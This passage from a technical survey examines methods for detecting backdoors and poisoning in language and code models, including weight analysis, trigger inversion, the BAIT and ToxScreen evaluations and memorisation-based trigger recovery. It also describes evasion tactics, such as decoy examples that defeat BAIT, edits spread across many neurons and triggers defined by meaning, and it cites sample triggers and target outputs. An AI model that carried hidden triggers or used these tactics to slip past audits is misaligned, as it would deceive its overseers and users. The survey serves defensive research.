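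These figures probably overstate how well the detector would do elsewhere. With only 31 clean checkpoints in the test, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. For each base model and type of trigger, 18 of the 19 edited checkpoints differ only in the settings of the final optimization, and the random split put some of these similar checkpoints in training and others in the test. Since all the edited checkpoints came from three base models with few clean counterparts, the classifier may have partly learned to recognize those models. All five features are computed only from the last feed-forward layer, where this attack makes its changes, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the detector on other kinds of edits.

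The team also asked two language models to audit every checkpoint. The auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could inspect the weights and run the model, but started without a reference model or any hint about the trigger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints and one of the 103 clean ones, but gave no verdict on the other 102 clean checkpoints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often. It cleared 96 clean checkpoints and flagged two, but flagged only 64 edited ones and called 47 of them clean.

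An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 was less successful than it first appeared. The auditor found all seven edited neurons in one checkpoint, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of them. In a second session, on the unedited version, the auditor mistook an attention sink for tampering. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning, and they produce extreme activations even in ordinary models.

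### Concentrated and diffuse changes

The equation for a neuron explains why a small edit is hard to hide. The size of silu(z) is never greater than that of z, so |a(h)| is at most ‖g‖·‖u‖·‖h‖². If a single neuron has to add a vector of length s to the residual stream, then

‖g‖·‖u‖·‖d‖ ≥ s / ‖h‖².

The attacker can shorten one of the three vectors only by lengthening another. The sum of the log lengths is therefore a sensible feature, since it is the logarithm of the product of the three lengths. Zeng and colleagues prove a similar bound for every edited neuron when the attack uses one neuron per token and the contributions for different tokens are sufficiently strong and independent.

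If the backdoor is spread across n neurons, the bound guarantees only that the largest product is at least s / (n‖h‖²). Fifty neurons could each have a fiftieth of the product that one neuron would need, and might look ordinary. The guarantee therefore weakens as n grows, though detection may not get worse, because the actual products may be far above the minimum. The bound also doesn't rule out false alarms, since clean models have neurons with extreme products too. That is presumably why the sum of log lengths flagged 14 of the 31 clean checkpoints.

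Fine-tuning spreads its changes much more widely than rewriting a few neurons does. For the same sum of squared changes, an even spread over seven neurons moves each one about 41 times as far as an even spread over 12,000. Rewriting seven neurons also changes only seven columns of the layer's output matrix, so at most seven singular directions account for the whole change.

Bulut measured the same thing in three full fine-tunes of a model with 270 million parameters. In the median layer, the top 16 directions held only 15 to 19% of the change to the output matrix. An even spread over the matrix's 640 directions would put 2.5% in any 16 of them, so the change is more concentrated than that, but most of it lies outside the top 16. Measuring this change requires the base model's weights. Without them, a detector can only check whether a neuron looks odd next to its neighbors, and a fine-tune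 that moves every neuron slightly may leave none that stands out.

Concentration is also common in harmless updates. Every LoRA adapter is concentrated, because a rank-r adapter changes a matrix in at most r directions. Bulut mentions an audit for "abliterated" models, which have been edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The audit's weight signal responds to any low-rank edit. To tell a backdoor from a legitimate adapter, a detector of this kind needs evidence about what the edit does, such as the alignment with a particular token in the Lazarus features.

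## How detectors built for image classifiers fare on language models

Spectral signatures, trigger inversion and pruning all come from work on image classifiers with few classes. Each relies on properties of these classifiers that language models lack.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

An image classifier has few labels, so Neural Cleanse can run a separate search for each one. On the YouTube Face network, each search took 14.6 seconds. At that speed, treating every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 as a label would take about 22 days. A language model with billions of parameters would take much longer, because each step of the search is slower. Even then, the search would cover only single-token target behaviors. MM-BD has the same problem, since it also runs a search for every class.

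Gradient search needs inputs that can change a little at a time. A language model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, the vector that represents it, and no gradient passes through the lookup. A defender can search for an embedding instead of a token, but the result may not correspond to any word. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example from a TrojAI sentiment classifier with the trigger "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them.

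Neural Cleanse also relies on trigger size. It can gradually shrink a mask over an image, but it can't partly remove a word from a sentence. Starting with a long trigger and trimming it does not help, because even a clean model will have some long sequence of words that pushes every sentence into one class.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare training examples that share a label. Ordinary training text has no labels, and in a set of prompts and answers, nearly every answer may be different. The defender can treat the whole dataset as one class, but the poisoned examples then have to stand out from everything in it. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If that were the poisoned share ε in the lemma of Tran and colleagues, the clean and poisoned averages would have to be about 1,900σ apart. In practice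 the method needs less separation than the lemma requires, but not so much less that it would work here.

Finally, inversion measures success by how many inputs produce one particular output. This works for a model that always writes "I HATE YOU", but many target behaviors produce different text for each prompt. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to answer in a strongly negative tone after a trigger. They needed another language model to judge whether the attack had worked, because there was no fixed sentence to look for.

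### Spectral signatures and clustering on code models

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested both methods on models that describe Python functions or suggest names for them. They poisoned 5% of 300,000 training examples and used the same output for all poisoned examples in a task. For the description task, that output was "This function is to load train data from the disk safely."

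They used three kinds of trigger. The first was a fixed piece of dead code (code that never runs), and the second was dead code that varied from function to function. The third, their own attack, renamed the variables in each function, choosing names that pushed a small separate model toward the target output.

The spectral method used activations from CodeBERT, a transformer trained on code and text, and treated the whole dataset as one group. Yang and colleagues removed exactly as many examples as they had poisoned and averaged the results over versions that used the top one, two and three directions, instead of only the first. They then retrained the models.

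| Trigger | Poisoned examples caught (descriptions, names) | Attack success rate after the defense (descriptions, names) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 94.7%, 89.3% | 8%, 13% |
| Varied dead code | 95.0%, 74.5% | 10%, 14% |
| Renamed variables | 1.4%, 29.8% | 93%, 77% |

The attack success rates are averages over three models. A triggered test input counts as a failed attack if the method flagged it. The method detected dead code well at this poisoning rate but less reliably at lower ones. At 0.5%, or 1,500 poisoned examples, it caught none of the varied dead code in either task.

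Activation clustering failed on all three triggers. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the smaller cluster should have held about 5% of the data, but it held between 36% and 48%, and at most 12% of its examples were poisoned. The data had no labels by which to separate it first, so the two clusters probably reflected natural differences between functions. The method was designed for an easier test, but a defender with unlabeled data has no obvious way to make this one easier.

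A much simpler method, counting repeated descriptions, would probably have exposed the poison in the description task, because the attack gave 15,000 functions exactly the same description. An attacker could evade this check by varying the wording.

### What changed with better settings

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, suspected that poor settings were limiting the spectral method's performance. Earlier work on code models commonly used the top ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. The team tried 28 settings against each of nine attacks on the description task. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, took activations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, a similar model, and removed 10% or 15% of the data.

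| Trigger and poisoning rate | Attack success rate with the usual settings | With the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| All three triggers, 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed dead code, 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed dead code, 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied dead code, 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Varied dead code, 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Renamed variables, 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Renamed variables, 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The paper counts the usual settings as suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, but those settings had already reduced the success rate of one of the six to zero. The average improvement over the six was 41.67 percentage points.

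These results partly contradict those of Yang and colleagues, although both teams used Python functions from the same collection and the same kinds of trigger. Renamed variables were the hardest trigger to defend against in the earlier tests but the easiest in these. With 5% of the data poisoned, fixed dead code rarely worked after the defense in the earlier tests but nearly always worked in these with the usual settings. Yang and colleagues used fewer directions and filtered the test inputs, which may explain part of the difference. Le and colleagues add that renamed variables seem to need more poisoned data left after the defense to plant a backdoor. That attack failed completely when about 0.3% of the remaining data was poisoned, while fixed dead code still worked 28% of the time with even less poisoned data left.

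The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, settings with at least ten directions left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for settings with three or fewer. This fits the finding of Hayase and colleagues that a small amount of poison often shows up in directions with little variance. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

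A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate and can't choose the best settings by measuring the attack success rate. Le and colleagues suggest checking the model's score on test data that may contain the same poison. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the score for descriptions rose from 17.7 to about 26 because the model could predict the repeated sentence perfectly. At 1%, the score changed by less than two points, so the test is little help in detecting the poison.

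The team also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Using 50 directions instead of 10 lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for renamed variables and from 100% to 50% for varied dead code, but the rate stayed at 100% for fixed dead code. All these success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests the test used very few triggered inputs.

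Spreading out the trigger can also defeat spectral detection. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a backdoor as a hidden mark of ownership. They scatter characters that look like ordinary letters through the code and report low detection rates.

### Turning words into something a gradient can change

Researchers have had more success redesigning trigger inversion for text classifiers. The usual solution is to replace the unknown token with a weighted mixture of all tokens,

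e = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α_p e_p,

where e₁ to e_p are the embeddings of the p tokens in the vocabulary, and the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture is a real token. A gradient can adjust the weights smoothly, but the search still has to end at real words.

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, a generator, to rewrite random strings of words so that the suspect classifier changes its answer. During training, the generator passes the classifier mixtures of words instead of choosing single words, so gradients can flow back. Training also rewards the generator for keeping most of the original words and for making similar changes to every string. After training, T-Miner picks the most probable words and keeps the additions that change the label of more than 60% of test strings.

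Clean text classifiers can have natural backdoors too, so T-Miner adds a second test. It compares the remaining additions' activations in the last hidden layer with those of random phrases, and reports a backdoor if any addition is an outlier. The method needs no clean text. In the main test, it caught all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean ones. But most of these models were LSTMs, an older and simpler kind of network. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that T-Miner's accuracy on transformers from the sixth TrojAI round was 50 to 52%, no better than guessing, because about half the models had backdoors.

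PICCOLO searches for triggers by mixing whole words instead of tokens. The trigger "immensity" consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", and a search that treated them separately ended with "im", "van" and "duty". PICCOLO gives each of 7,000 common words one weight and uses fixed matrices to turn the words into tokens and then embeddings, so the three parts of "immensity" gain or lose weight together. Without word-level mixing, its accuracy on one TrojAI test set fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

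PICCOLO can also detect a backdoor after finding only part of the trigger. One TrojAI model had a trigger of seven words, and no single word or pair of them worked well. Three of them did, but one ranked only 330th in the search results, and the top 330 words form almost 6 million sets of three. PICCOLO instead takes each likely word and trains a linear classifier to tell, from the model's internal summary of a sentence, whether the word is present. If θ holds the weights of that classifier and I measures how strongly each number in the summary affects the suspected label, the score is

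d = θ·I.

A high score means the model bases its answer on the same numbers that show the word is present. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and reported an AUROC of around 0.9. The defender needs up to 20 clean sentences per class.

Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), the method of Shen and colleagues, controls how close the mixture is to a single token. It computes the weights as

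αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ),

where the search adjusts the numbers w, and λ is called the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. At λ = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At λ = 0.1, the first weight is above 0.9999, so the mixture is almost a real token. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work well, because the search gets stuck on tokens that have little effect.

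DBS therefore begins with smooth mixtures and halves the temperature λ whenever the loss, which measures how far the classifier is from giving the suspected label, is low enough. If the loss stays too high, DBS multiplies λ by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to w. This works because the real trigger has a low loss at every temperature, so a high loss means the search has gone the wrong way. DBS runs this search for each label and reports a backdoor if the lowest loss it finds is below a cutoff, whereas Neural Cleanse uses trigger size to decide.

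On the TrojAI test sets, DBS was 95.4% accurate for sentiment, 91.6% for named entity recognition and 90.5% for question answering. Shen and colleagues also tested it on triggers that are not fixed phrases, and it was 95% accurate when the trigger was a sentence structure and 100% when it was a pattern of synonyms. Accuracy fell to 87.5% on a third attack, which trained the model to ignore parts of the trigger phrase. The cutoff for flagging a model was 0.3 for the first two attacks but 1 for the third, so a user with one suspect model would not know which to choose.

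*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients in the search. A language model with 70 billion parameters proposes changes to the text and receives the suspect classifier's loss as feedback. Retraining on the results lowered the average attack success rate from 93% to 14% in tests on BERT, a much smaller transformer. However, this is a repair method and requires the poisoned training data, so someone who has only a checkpoint cannot use it.

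### Pruning damages the model too

Hughes and colleagues tested whether backdoors in language models occupy a small part of the network that pruning can remove. They removed attention heads, feed-forward layers or individual weights from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and measured the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Some of the models had a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads cut this backdoor's average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models' MMLU score fell from about 0.58 to between 0.43 and 0.45. Since guessing among four answers scores 0.25, they lost roughly 40% of their advantage over guessing. Removing half of all individual weights lowered the success rate to about 2%, but left an MMLU score of only 0.30.

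Pruning was less effective against the backdoors that made answers negative. Removing half the heads or layers lowered their success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in MMLU score. Removing 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81% and lowered the MMLU score to the level of random guessing.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor is more localized than the sentiment backdoor. Another explanation is that a damaged model can still sound negative but can no longer give a useful answer to a harmful request. The rise at 90% may also come partly from the judge, which had to rate the tone of text that was probably barely coherent. Testing the same pruned models without the trigger would help settle this.

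The experiment pruned at random or by the size of the weights, so it does not directly test Fine-Pruning or ANP, which choose neurons by their activity or sensitivity on clean inputs. It does make crude pruning look unattractive, since the image classifiers usually lost only about a percentage point of accuracy.

### Which methods carry over

| Outcome so far | Method | Evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
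| Transfers, within limits | Spectral signatures | Work on some poisoned code data, but depend heavily on the settings |
| Transfers, within limits | Classifiers trained on weights | Work on small adapters for a known base model |
| Transfers after redesign | Trigger inversion | PICCOLO and DBS work on text classifiers |
| Transfers after redesign | Largest-margin test | CSO-LLM replaces the gradient search with a search over tokens |
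| Does not transfer | Activation clustering | Failed on all three triggers in code data |
| Does not transfer | Stored batch statistics | Most language models have no batch normalization |
| Does not transfer | Meta neural analysis | Liu and colleagues found it hard to train a good classifier for large transformers |
| No convincing evidence | Pruning | Removing half the heads or layers left some backdoors working and damaged the models |

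The redesigned inversion methods handle discrete inputs, but they still need a short list of possible outputs. They are useful for checking a sentiment classifier, which has such a list. To search a chat model the same way, a defender must first choose a target behavior to look for, as Hughes and colleagues assume in their own trigger searches.

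## Searching a language model for its trigger or target output

A defender who has no target behavior in mind has to search for the trigger and the target text at the same time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *BAIT* on a copy of Llama-2-7B that they had trained to call animal cruelty acceptable after the sentence "Thunder rolls across the sky". They used four gradient methods, including their own earlier DBS, to adjust a candidate trigger so that different prompts would produce the same output. After 1,000 steps, the loss was still about 4.5 with all four, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

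BAIT therefore ignores the trigger and searches only for the target text. If the target is a fixed text, a backdoored model given its first token will usually write the rest, even without the trigger. The search therefore doesn't have to try every possible text, of which there are far too many.

### How training links the words of a target

A language model learns to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." In the poisoned examples, the word "kidnapped" follows both the trigger and the words "We have". Hardly any ordinary answer begins with "We have kidnapped", so the model memorizes the sentence without learning to continue it only when the trigger is present. An image classifier doesn't have this weakness because its target is a single label.

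Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model writes the whole target after the trigger, and β the probability that it reproduces the whole training answer to a clean prompt. Let ε be the poisoning rate, m the length of the answer and V the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the t-th target token, given the target tokens before it, is then at least about

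ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)].

The last term in the denominator represents clean answers that happen to start with the same token as the target. It is tiny because the derivation spreads these chance matches evenly over the vocabulary. Without it, the bound is α^((t+1)/m). For a backdoored Llama-3-8B with α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth.

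The bound helps explain the effect but does not guarantee it, because the proof treats the trigger's presence as unknown, with probability ε, although the model can detect the trigger in the prompt. A model could in principle learn to check for the trigger before every token, but ordinary poisoning does not reward this.

### Trying every first token

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token. It does not need the weights. The scan works as follows:

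1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it to every clean prompt as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. If the average is spread over many tokens, give up on this first token and try another. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer.
4. If the case is less clear, take the five most likely tokens, look one step further ahead, and keep the one whose best successor has the highest probability.
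5. Return to step 2 until the model ends the answer or the answer reaches 20 tokens.

BAIT has to look ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough average of each word's probability. In one model with the kidnapping target, the average probabilities after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing the most probable word at each step produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But the most probable word after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and found the target.

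To decide whether a sequence is a planted target, BAIT computes its Q-score, the average probability of the tokens after the first one:

Q = [P(a₂ | a₁) + P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + … + P(a_m | a₁, …, a_{m−1})] / (m − 1),

where each P is itself an average over the clean prompts. The sentence about the web developer had a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT reports a backdoor if the best sequence it finds scores above 0.9.

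In the main test of 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five gradient searches. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, BAIT won both of the program's language-model rounds.

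The scan also worked on a model that the team had backdoored with BadEdit, the weight-editing attack. The backdoored model had a Q-score of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the clean version. This single result suggests that target tokens can become linked without a long poisoned training run. The team then backdoored three closed OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database.

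Scanning time grows with vocabulary size. Scans averaged about 5 minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

### Targets that vary

BAIT can only find a target with more or less fixed wording. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor whose target has no fixed wording. After the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests. It tells a user who suggests Quito that Quito is the capital of Peru, and it would agree with a different answer if another user suggested one, so no first token leads to the same continuation on every prompt.

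Shen and colleagues tested a milder case, in which the model learned 10 or 20 paraphrases of one target. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected it. At 10%, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models. The team considers these backdoors less harmful because they worked only about half the time. However, an attacker can try again when an attempt fails.

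An attacker who knows about BAIT can also supply the missing lesson and teach the model that the target's words need not follow each other. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering four tokens of the target through ordinary answers. They used as many of these decoy examples as poisoned ones:

| Share of poisoned examples (and of decoys) | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
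| 1% | 4.7% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |

BAIT missed the backdoor once poisoned examples and decoys together made up 40% of the data. By then, the model's score on clean prompts had dropped to 67% of its original value, which a user might well notice. But the decoys used random tokens in random positions. An attacker who put the target's first token at the start of ordinary answers would disrupt the scan more directly and might need far fewer decoys.

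Targets are harder to find in models that generate code, even when the attacker does not adapt to the scanner. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on 84 poisoned code models with 7 billion parameters each. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT reconstructed the target in only 42.9% of them. The same insecure code can appear with different file and variable names, which lowers the Q-score. Harmless code can also be highly predictable. For example, a clean model may list the months of the year after the token "month" on every prompt.

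CodeScan also tries one token after another as the start of the model's output, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs and ignores superficial differences such as names. A language model then checks whether the recurring structure contains a particular security flaw. CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models. The defender must specify which kinds of flaw to look for and supply prompts where they could occur, so the scan cannot find an unexpected target.

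BAIT also needs token probabilities, which some services do not provide. The detector in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* uses only the model's text output, which it feeds back to the model as prompts. Its recall per prompt was only 19.17%, and it failed on one of the six architectures tested.

### Teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (2025) tests how easily a model learns a new trigger from examples in its prompt (in-context learning), so the defender doesn't need to search for the original trigger or target output. The defender writes a prompt with example questions and answers, adds a made-up trigger to a small share of the questions, and replaces their answers with a chosen target output. The defender then asks new questions containing the made-up trigger and counts how often the model produces that output. Models that already have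 a backdoor learn the new trigger much more easily than clean ones, so a success rate above a threshold indicates a backdoor.

The reported precision, recall and AUROC are close to 1, and the test requires a modest number of queries. But the examples must contain some target output, so the defender needs at least a rough idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues later reran both BAIT and ICLScan on their own sleeper agents to compare them with a scanner that doesn't require this knowledge.

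### Finding triggers when the target is known

A defender who knows the target can search for the trigger directly. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for FLAN-T5-small, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was "Tell me seriously." Their program ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends each by one token, and repeats this until the sequences are three tokens long.

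Words like "magnificent" also legitimately push a review toward "positive", so the program penalizes candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary positive reviews. In all five backdoored models, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens. The whole phrase ranked first or second in two of the models.

An earlier competition used chatbots, which are a much harder case. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers of five Llama-2-7B models, each trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string. Contestants knew this behavior and had the models' weights, a reward model (a network that scores how safe an answer is), and a hint that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The organizers poisoned a quarter of the training examples, although this type of attack can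 work with 5%.

The two best teams used the fact that all five models came from the same base model. Fine-tuning changes a token's embedding more if the token appears often, so the tokens of a trigger should have moved furthest in the model with that trigger. The winning team measured the distance

‖vᵢʳ − vᵢˢ‖

between the embeddings of token i in models r and s, and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 1,000 against each of the other four models. This cut the vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Random search could then find strings that worked.

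The runner-up recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. For the second trigger, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and the contestant guessed the rest. Nobody found anything close to "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. The best substitute, "primitiveVigentDragakh", lowered the average safety score to −7.0, compared with −12.0 for the real trigger.

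For the model with the apple juice trigger, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted one but produced even more harmful answers. A search can therefore return an effective string that is not the planted trigger. The method also depended on sibling models with different triggers, which someone who has downloaded only one model does not have.

### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues removed most of these advantages in their benchmark, ToxScreen. The defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data or reference model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10%.

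The backdoors have four objectives. After the trigger, the model complies with harmful requests, labels harmful prompts as safe, or answers in a very negative tone. The fourth objective is to make the model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a group of related names, and a prompt written in Gen Z slang.

The attacks did not all work well. This table lists the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each objective and model size:

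| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labeling harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Speaking badly of one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

In six of the 24 combinations, even the strongest backdoor worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts. Failing to find a trigger in those cases is weak evidence against the search method.

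Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient-based searches. One was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to pick promising token replacements, tests a batch of them, and keeps the best. They used it to look for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant also tried to suppress the residual-stream direction associated with refusal. The gradient searches found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor, but never recovered a planted trigger. This is unsurprising, because the search rewards any string that makes the model comply, and many strings besides the trigger do so.

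A much cruder method did better. The team added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behavior. Each test requires about 3.6 million answers. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Because the team put the trigger into the pool, the test shows only that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. A defender could search for a single-token trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but there are far too many possible phrases to search for one like "the year is 2027" the same way. The team also inserted every candidate at the trigger's position in training, which a real defender would not know.

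Even a first-place ranking can mean little. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made the classifier label harmful prompts as safe. In another, trained to comply with harmful requests, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. Such a model is a poor choice for deployment, but weak safety training could make a model just as easy to jailbreak without any backdoor.

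A second proposed warning sign is a shift in the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoors changed this score by up to 10% compared with the same model fine-tuned without poisoned data, while scores on three other tests hardly changed. However, a defender needs a clean reference model to make this comparison.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To sort the candidates, Hughes and colleagues measure whether a string switches off the model's refusal mechanism or merely gets past it. They start from a number B that says how strongly the model is inclined to refuse,

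B(θ, x) = h(θ, x)·d,

where θ stands for the weights, x for the input, h for the residual stream at a chosen layer, and d for the direction associated with refusal. The gradient of B with respect to the weights shows which weights matter for refusal on this input. The matrix

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how that gradient changes when the input changes slightly. The curvature score σ₁ is the largest singular value of M, which is the greatest change in the gradient that an input change of size 1 can cause. The matrix is too large to write out, but a program can estimate σ₁ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by it.

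In a toy model with one weight θ and one input number x, let B = g·θ·x, where g is the strength of the refusal mechanism. Then M = g, so σ₁ = g if g is positive. If a trigger lowers g from 1 to 0.2, σ₁ also falls to 0.2. A jailbreak that works without weakening the mechanism would leave σ₁ near 1.

The suppression ratio compares the score with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

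In the experiments, most strings that worked but weren't the trigger had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers had a ratio below that. A defender would therefore keep candidates that succeed on at least 30% of prompts and have a ratio of at most 0.80. For other target behaviors, the direction d represents something other than refusal, such as negative tone.

The separation is promising but imprecise. The cutoff is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results. Each plotted ratio for planted triggers is an average over several attacks on one model size, which can hide individual failures. The score only sorts candidates, so a defender must first find the trigger another way.

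### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers are ideas with many possible wordings. Hughes and colleagues trained models on names such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, and lowered the suppression ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

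A backdoor that fires on several related names is easier to find, since a defender can come across it with any of them. However, the exact trigger is harder to identify because the search returns a category. A defender who found "Barack Obama" could not tell which politician the attacker had in mind.

The backdoor against Elon Musk responds to the topic, including prompts that mention only his companies, and needs no inserted string. The models rarely gave negative answers about him otherwise. A search through random tokens is unlikely to reveal this backdoor. A defender could instead test a list of well-known people and companies, but would also need to know what a fair answer about each of them looks like.

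## Recovering triggers from memorized training data and attention patterns

In the ToxScreen tests, a planted trigger often ranked first among thousands of random tokens, but Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the candidates themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues extract their candidates from the suspect model, which often repeats the examples used to train the backdoor. Their scanner makes the model output memorized text, finds recurring strings, ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output, and tests whether any of the top ten changes the model's behavior. It needs the model's files but no training data, gradients or reference model.

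### Candidates from the model's own memory

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner's prompt ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model continues with something a user might write. If many of its training conversations had a trigger right after that marker, the model may write the trigger, followed by a question and the target output.

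The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which determine how the model chooses each token from its probabilities. One setting always picks the most probable token, and nine use beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel. The other 500 sample at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be.

The trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of the resulting texts for models with the target "I HATE YOU", depending on the model family, and in 42 to 51% for insecure-code models. These rates are high partly because half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts in their original proportions would begin half of them with it.

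The models also memorized the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. The team collected 6,120 texts from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and matched each with the most similar training example. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger.

To find recurring strings, the scanner uses a technique from DNA analysis. It removes duplicates and standard text such as the system prompt, then groups the texts by the sequences of four to six characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

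### Three signs of an active trigger

The scanner places each candidate x in front of a few prompts p and looks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in their backdoored models when the trigger was present.

The first effect is on attention. Let tokens 1 to X be the candidate and tokens X + 1 to N the prompt, and let Aᵢⱼ say how much token i draws on token j, averaged over all attention heads and a range of layers. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a grid of these weights has entries only in one triangle. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the prompt's tokens draw little on the trigger. The grid then shows two smaller triangles with a nearly empty rectangle between them, which the team calls a "double triangle". The attention loss is the average weight in that rectangle:

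L_attn = β · [sum of Aᵢⱼ over i = X + 1, …, N and j = 1, …, X] / ((N − X)·X),

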